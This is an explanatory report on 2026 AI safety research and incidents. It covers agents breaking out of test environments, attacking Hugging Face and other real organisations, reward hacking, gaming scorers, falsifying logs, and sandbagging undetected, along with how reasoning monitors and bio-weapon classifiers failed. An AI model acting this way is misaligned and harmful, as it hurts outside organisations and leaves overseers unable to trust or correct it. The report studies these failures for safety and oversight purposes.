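Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 of its own production environments to find out what happens without such precautions. It chose environments that models had exploited in real training or that reviewers had found exploitable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the model learned to cheat in training and, in simulations, broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a company's systems even after describing them as real. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons.

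Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. Anthropic later ran a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July 2026. The deliberately mistrained model attacked in 38 per cent of runs (error range roughly 26 to 52 per cent), while eight ordinary Claude models never attacked.

The difference suggests that careful training matters a great deal. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from cheating alone, since the ordinary models also differ from the mistrained one in other parts of their training. A cleaner comparison would train a second copy for just as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The experiment also concentrated flaws that a normal training run would mix with sound tasks, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. Qi and colleagues reasonably call their model a plausible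 proxy for a run without precautions. *Some Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, follows up an earlier Anthropic finding and offers some outside support for the general effect, though its results have wide error bars.

The mistrained model appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader or gave it no chance to gain reward by misbehaving, which is discouraging even for a careful developer. One of the researchers wrote that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly reveal the problem. Qi and colleagues knew what to look for because they had created the fault themselves. They found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task in hand, so this was also a milder case than the system MIRI fears.

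Another decision at Anthropic shows how hard it is to know which precautions work. The company trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with a few early environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and stopping, and one version without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment, but within the usual variation between runs, and staff found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In later experiments, Anthropic restarted from a point midway through training and added more environments of this kind. It then rated how readily each model explained away a prohibition or a sign of danger, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 2.8 with the extra environments and 4.1 for the released model.

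Anthropic now calls leaving out the environments a mistake based on imperfect information. A developer with no customers to please would probably have kept them, or run the later experiments before deciding. Still, the tests Anthropic had at the time showed barely any difference between the two versions.

### Can AI do the missing research?

If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, AI systems might help find out how. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a modest version of this idea at Anthropic. They asked teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce one fault at a time in a small open-weight model. The ten faults included deception, flattery, reward hacking and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about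 half an hour on one chip and saw its score. It then tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. For example, a model that rises from 40 to 70 per cent on a test after training has closed half of the 60-point gap. For each fault, the researchers took the geometric mean over three to five tests, which is zero if any one result is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one test and neglecting another. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

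Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the method that scored best on the agents' own tests also improved results on the hidden test. Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. Training against a single test did not produce this general improvement, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

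The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, allowing each up to eight hours. The best automated method scored higher on all seven faults for which people proposed ideas. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence that agents can search many methods cheaply and leave people to refine the best ones.

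They also had a weaker model help align a stronger one, as a careful developer would eventually need to do. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72 per cent. The comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it had been working to improve its result on that same audit. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they warn that the result is not evidence about faults outside the ten.

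A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. The researchers excluded these attempts, and say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring itself.

### Why automated research could mislead a careful developer

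All ten faults already had public tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that the hardest parts of alignment research have no such tests. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more capable model. People's judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. Physicists, for example, long believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". Experiments eventually corrected them, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a superintelligence is safe may not survive long enough to correct the mistake.

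Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors harder to find, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards a research agent for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that people don't notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. And because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model, a thousand studies may contain the same mistake. A developer that treats those studies as independent confirmation will be far too confident in their results.

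Current AI models already sometimes cheat or misreport their work. According to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of cases. People can still catch most errors of this kind, but it is unclear whether they could do so in an argument about a system that understands the subject better than they do.

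Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, or break a difficult judgement into parts small enough to check. The first requires a good theory of what carries over, and existing versions of the second have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. Even a fully careful developer would have these gaps in knowledge.

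### What audits and monitors miss

In early September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of the severe misalignment that appeared when several Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and could not be solved by permitted means. When it later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs, respectively.

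These rates are hard to interpret because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. They may behave better in real situations, or they may explain away evidence that a target is real as readily as Mythos 5 did.

Monitoring can catch what audits miss, but it has weaknesses too. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use other models to check it for signs of trouble. When Anthropic ran one such monitor on the record of Mythos 5's break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about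 50 per cent. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after it knew what had gone wrong.

The value of reading a model's reasoning also depends on whether the model can disguise it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported on tests in which 13 models were asked to change how they reasoned, for instance by writing only in lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, often failing even after writing in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule. The researchers took this as a sign that models would also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor, but warned that this might not last.

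By September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages inside innocent text, and stresses that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

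OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The previous finding makes this result hard to interpret. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, but where a monitor relies on the model's reasoning, they could also mean that the monitor detects less of it. In a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

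Tomek Korbak, who worked on the earlier, reassuring study, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend. According to The Stack, he wrote that monitoring reasoning "has no good substitute now". The reason that monitoring is becoming harder matters for the dispute about causes. TNW (2026) described reports that OpenAI may have limited the visibility of Astra's output to make the model more capable. The company hasn't confirmed this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting". If developers are giving up readable reasoning to gain performance, a careful developer with no rivals could choose to keep it, but it couldn't if models become harder to read simply because they become more capable.

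### Hard, or beyond present knowledge?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish two ways in which alignment research could fail without any sabotage. Researchers might find no solution and know it, or they might wrongly believe they had found one. The first failure would not harm our imaginary developer, which has no rivals and could stop and wait. The second would lead it to a catastrophe, so a fully careful developer's safety depends on whether it could tell that its research had failed.

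Researchers can test some of this with present models. They could give auditors a set of models, some with hidden faults like those of Anthropic's mistrained model, without telling them which models have faults or what kind. If careful auditors find nearly all the faults, and continue to do so as models become more capable, that would favour "hard but solvable". If they find fewer in each generation despite more time and staff, the limit is knowledge. Developers could also try to predict a new model's faults before they train it, which requires some understanding of where faults come from, whereas patching a fault after an incident does not. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on earlier generations of models, whose faults researchers already know.

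So far the evidence is mixed. The most encouraging sign is that Anthropic's newest models are less prone to explaining away inconvenient evidence, even though the company had not been tracking this tendency. Improvements made for other reasons seem to have reduced it. Anthropic also believes that current training methods can probably deal with the specific faults behind the 2026 incidents. But it never found a single root cause for those incidents, and it discovered how serious the problems were only after real harm had occurred. OpenAI's newest model is also harder to monitor than the one before.

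For models of today's ability, this favours "hard but solvable with care". For superintelligence, the tests can provide stronger evidence against control than for it. If careful developers repeatedly miss faults in weak models, we should expect them to miss faults in strong ones too. Even if they find the faults, MIRI can still reply that none of the models they examined had a real opportunity to take over. An optimist would need a tested explanation of why results from weak systems carry over to strong ones, and nobody has one yet. Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to be confident, calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful models "an unsolved technical challenge".

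## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show about causes?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data sets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an outside analysis the same day. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed smaller incidents that summer. With these accounts, we can examine individual decisions and ask what a careful person would have done differently.

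### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in isolated environments that are supposed to have no uncontrolled route to the internet. The agents could install software from an internal package store, and many of them shared one login for it. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that, by mistake, depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the package store, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and so came to use the store as a message board.

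By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store while taking ExploitGym, a security test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see the most its models could do. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Investigating staff traced the activity to the test and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

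The agents continued for another week, until their activity crashed the store late on 4 July and responders discovered the takeover. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and set up a fresh copy. It resumed security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the message board and its significance, although staff had identified it ten days earlier.

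Within a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet, and they soon built a new message board. They collected Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used the credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private collections of code.

Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI, unaware of its part in it, contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into OpenAI's own cloud systems, led OpenAI to discover its role. It connected the two events on 20 July and announced its responsibility on 21 July.

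### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR and Redwood in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 transcripts (logs of what each agent wrote and did). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

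Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

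OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. The motive matters for prevention because a developer could remove the answers from the internet and still have agents that attack outsiders to learn about the scorer.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the agents received. According to Wijk and colleagues' general description, the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and looked for ways round it. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined the attack because they expected the results to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, behaviour that testing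 one agent at a time would not have revealed.

OpenAI did not know about the attack, so it did not deliberately end it. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The investigation covers the agents much better than OpenAI's staff. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded. We therefore depend almost entirely on OpenAI's own account for what its staff knew on 27 June and 7 July.

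### A test environment that Anthropic did not check

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own security tests on 23 July. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had examined 141,006 test runs and that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open.

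In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

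None of these models had to break out of containment. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits and stated that there was no internet access, so a model that found a connection might conclude that the whole internet was part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends forbidding internet access instead of stating that there is none.

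The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had overlooked and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The same partner had built all four tests.

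### The same behaviour at a government institute

AISI does not sell models, so its incident is a useful comparison. Between 25 and 28 July, it tested several models on security challenges in 122 runs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI wrote that the attempts failed and that, to its knowledge, they did no real-world harm.

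AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives models internet access and switches off some safety filters to test what they can do. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and, Cyber Daily reports, began investigating within an hour. It found the problem in days, while Anthropic took months. But AISI had begun these runs four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked a real company, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* says AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

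Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Earlier, in May, METR published a study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

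### The decisions one by one

The table applies the same questions to each main decision. The entries on cost are judgements, not figures from the organisations.

| Decision | What a careful actor would have done | Cost in competitive position | Did a method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May: an internal team saw forbidden communication and internet access, but the route stayed open. | Alert the security staff and close the route. | Small: staff time and perhaps a short delay. | Yes. |
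| OpenAI, June and July: agents worked for long periods on tasks that might be impossible. | Remove doubtful tasks, or watch those runs closely. | Small, but the test would reveal less about the models' full abilities. | Partly. It is hard to prove that a task is impossible. |
| OpenAI, 27 June: on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. | Stop the run until someone understood what the agents were doing. | Small: one test would have finished later. | Yes. |
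| OpenAI, 7 July: security tests resumed after repairs. | Review the agents' behaviour first, and add barriers that did not depend on the package store. | Uncertain: perhaps weeks of delay. | Partly. Nobody could list every unknown flaw, but separate barriers could limit the damage. |
| OpenAI, 8 to 19 July: tests ran without adequate monitoring. | Monitor test agents as closely as internal coding agents. | Moderate: computing power and staff. | Largely, though monitors miss some behaviour. |
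| Anthropic, January to July: the company relied on a partner's settings. | Check the connection before each run and review all the transcripts. | Small. | Yes. |
| AISI, 25 July: agents had open internet access without explicit limits. | State the limits and stop any run that broke them. | None, since AISI sells no models. | Largely. |

Most of these entries point to failures of competence. The decision on 27 June is the clearest case, although hindsight makes it look easier than it was. Perrow argued that the warnings before Three Mile Island stood out only in retrospect, but OpenAI's staff had already identified this warning and traced its source. The agents were attacking OpenAI's own package store, not the target they had been given, which weakens the possible defence that hacking is normal in a hacking test. Such behaviour also had no visible consequences for weeks, which fits the normalisation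 of deviance.

The restart on 7 July is harder to judge. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but the agents then used a different one that nobody had known about, so more diligent staff could not have repaired it. But the staff knew that agents had just discovered one unknown flaw, so they had reason to expect another and to stop relying on the package store to contain the agents. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from this research environment altogether and required stronger isolation, both of which it could have done in early July.

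A longer pause in testing would not directly have delayed a product, because OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the attack. The pause may still have weakened OpenAI's competitive position indirectly, since research models can help developers build later products, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether this one would have done so. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model anyway. Stopping one test in June would have been far less disruptive, though the staff on call could not have known that.

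### The companies' explanations and their critics

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents. None of these was rare in OpenAI's tests. The company had trained the model to be persistent, and its staff had seen the messages in May. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI may not have expected the combination, but it had most of the information it needed to expect trouble.

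OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that training had rewarded some agents for probing their environment, the kind of fault described in the previous section. According to *OpenAI*, a report by the security news site CyberScoop, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The blogger thezvi (2026) objected in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI reflected very little on its decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI says it is reviewing its response process separately.

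OpenAI's new procedures imply that the old ones were inadequate. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. On 27 June staff let the run continue even though they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents in them. Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

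In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated. In September, it revised that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to cause harm to complete a task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the environments as intended. That makes the incidents competence failures under the one-actor test, but careful configuration would not have changed the models' tendencies, which would matter again the next time a barrier failed.

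US Representative Greg Casar was not satisfied with Anthropic's answers. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) pointed out that the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and argued that nothing suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The January case, which even the first review missed, supports him. Casar also complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not said whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. The answer would show whether somebody ignored a warning or nobody was watching. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript.

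Irregular has emphasised how fast the technology is changing. In a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, it said that advancing models need "more carefully controlled" testing environments. That is true, but existing methods are enough to check whether a computer is connected to the internet.

Other critics blame the lack of rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that companies still report such incidents voluntarily, and he wants reporting to be mandatory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, complained that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy than a company running thousands of agents. Their explanation is structural, but it doesn't depend on competition, because weak oversight can leave careless companies uncorrected even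 if no rival is rushing them.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that isolation would have prevented its own incidents. Closing an open connection is enough to contain a model that isn't trying to escape, but OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws. A careful developer can add more barriers but can't be sure how many a more capable model would get through.

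Pinsent Masons notes that some sceptics wondered whether the disclosures were publicity stunts to show off powerful models. That is a poor explanation of the largest case, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### What several failures together suggest

OpenAI and Anthropic made similar omissions, which may reflect the companies' shared situation more than the individuals involved. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding rather than research runs. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, but says this effort missed evaluations, particularly those run by third parties. Both companies seem to have assumed that a test was contained because they had designed it to be.

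Competition might explain this omission if it left too few people to check the tests, but the published accounts do not establish that. AISI, which had no customers to lose, also underestimated what the agents would do, so this kind of failure can happen without competitive pressure. Such pressure may still have made it more likely at the companies. Staffing records, launch schedules and internal messages from the days before 7 July would be better evidence of whether it did. Some of these may emerge from official investigations, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

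The cases at different organisations are also not fully independent. Mythos 5 was involved at both Anthropic and AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol at both OpenAI and AISI, and a single partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. After the first two companies disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein warned that the disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases and METR's 44 incidents make a pattern more likely but do not establish its cause. Anthropic found incidents from as early as January once it looked, so the cluster of disclosures in July and August does not mean that the behaviour suddenly became common then. Developers that have not looked may have missed incidents too.

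Rare behaviour becomes likely to appear when developers run enough tests. According to Lowenstein, Anthropic's first review found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If each run independently had that chance, 100,000 runs would have about a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one case. The real chances are uneven, because four of the six runs repeated the same test. Still, a developer that sees nothing wrong in a hundred runs of a test can't assume that the next hundred thousand will be safe. AISI found a higher rate, 10 runs in 122, or about 8 per cent, but the two figures are hard to compare because the models, tasks and conditions differed.

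More care at OpenAI alone would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but not Anthropic's earlier incidents. If every organisation had taken the precautions in the table, most of the known incidents would probably not have happened. As with self-driving cars in Arizona, the individual cases look like competence failures, while the wider risk is collective. But OpenAI's openness did help Anthropic, which might not have searched its transcripts otherwise.

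### How far the evidence reaches

All of these tests reduced or removed the safeguards that protect ordinary users. OpenAI found in later experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. When Anthropic gave a similar assurance, Casar objected that nobody outside the company could check it without the logs. Even if both companies are right, they will keep testing models without these protections, because they need to know what the models can do if the protections fail.

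The harm was also small compared with a catastrophe. The agents stole code and credentials, and Opus 4.7 deleted some records, but nobody is known to have died. People could still stop the agents once they noticed them, so the incidents do not meet the definition of a full loss of control. The agents' aims were also narrow. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did try to hide their actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did so to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

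The agents' methods could still make incidents harder for people to investigate. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made the log misrepresent what it did. These were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. If later agents get better at falsifying logs, developers could lose the evidence they need to learn from an incident.

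We may learn more about the human decisions from METR's next investigation. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, compared with the six days at OpenAI.

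## Can careful engineering prevent weaponisation?

In the incidents of 2026, AI agents acted against the wishes of the companies testing them. In weaponisation, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. If that person is a terrorist using a commercial model, the developer opposes the attack and can put obstacles in the way. But when a government builds a weapon for its own armed forces, the engineers share its aim, so they use careful engineering to make the weapon work.

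### What a developer's safeguards do

Anthropic guards against biological weapons in several ways. It trains its Claude models on principles that forbid them to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Because users can sometimes get round a trained refusal with a disguised request, or jailbreak, the company added classifiers in mid-2025. These are separate programs that detect and block output related to such weapons. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the classifiers a "second line of defense". Staff also look for suspicious patterns of use and shut down operations they find.

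Deciding what to block is the hard part, because the knowledge used to make a weapon may also help make a vaccine. To revise the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote a detailed description of forbidden and permitted content, asked experts to comment on it, used it to create new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says the new version blocks far fewer harmless requests and still generally catches harmful ones.

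When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop about ten dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones. Better engineering can improve both rates. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker may send exactly the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from the words alone.

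Anthropic published five cases of this problem in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users were working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Their subjects included toxins, bird flu and the virus family that includes smallpox. One wanted help with a grant application to study how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and escapes immunity. Anthropic could not establish whether any of them intended harm.

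Safeguards do not cost much. Amodei put the classifiers at close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Observer also cites a reported gross margin of 40 per cent for Anthropic, so running the models took up at most 60 per cent of revenue. The classifiers would then cost no more than about 3 per cent of revenue. A rival that left them out would gain only a small price advantage, though it might also win over scientists tired of having their requests refused.

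### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the classifiers had not run on any traffic from the outside contractors who converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

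The cause was a software flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. Exchanges that should have raised an alert therefore left no record to review. One fault disabled two protections, as with the paired seals on Challenger. Contractor vetting was also weak. Outside vendors did it, and many could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

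Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent through the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have been useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. This is reassuring, but a request disguised well enough to get past a classifier might also have got past Sonnet 5.

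The same platforms had a second failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic found that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

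The filter gap is as clear a competence failure as the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June. Anthropic had a working method but had failed to apply it everywhere. Sending one forbidden test request through each platform every week would have revealed the gap within days, with almost no effort. No rival's behaviour made that check difficult. Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its previous report, in February.

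*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) is less critical of the mistake itself than of how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect. Anthropic agrees that the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company raised its rating of chemical and biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

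The same report also changes Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. This change is harder to classify. A company might make such a change because it understands the danger better, or because the old threshold had become inconvenient. thezvi argues that developers should honour such thresholds even when they seem not to fit the case, since a commitment that gives way under pressure is worth little.

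### How much does AI help a novice?

The value of these safeguards depends on how much an unprotected model would help an attacker. Anthropic called them a precaution when it introduced them with Claude Opus 4. It had no proof that the model was dangerous, but it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. In December 2025, AISI reported that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems.

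Those results concern what a model can write, not what a beginner can then do in a laboratory, which takes practice as well as instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the other group.

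The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. In their argument about pandemics, Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge, and this trial gives that assumption little support.

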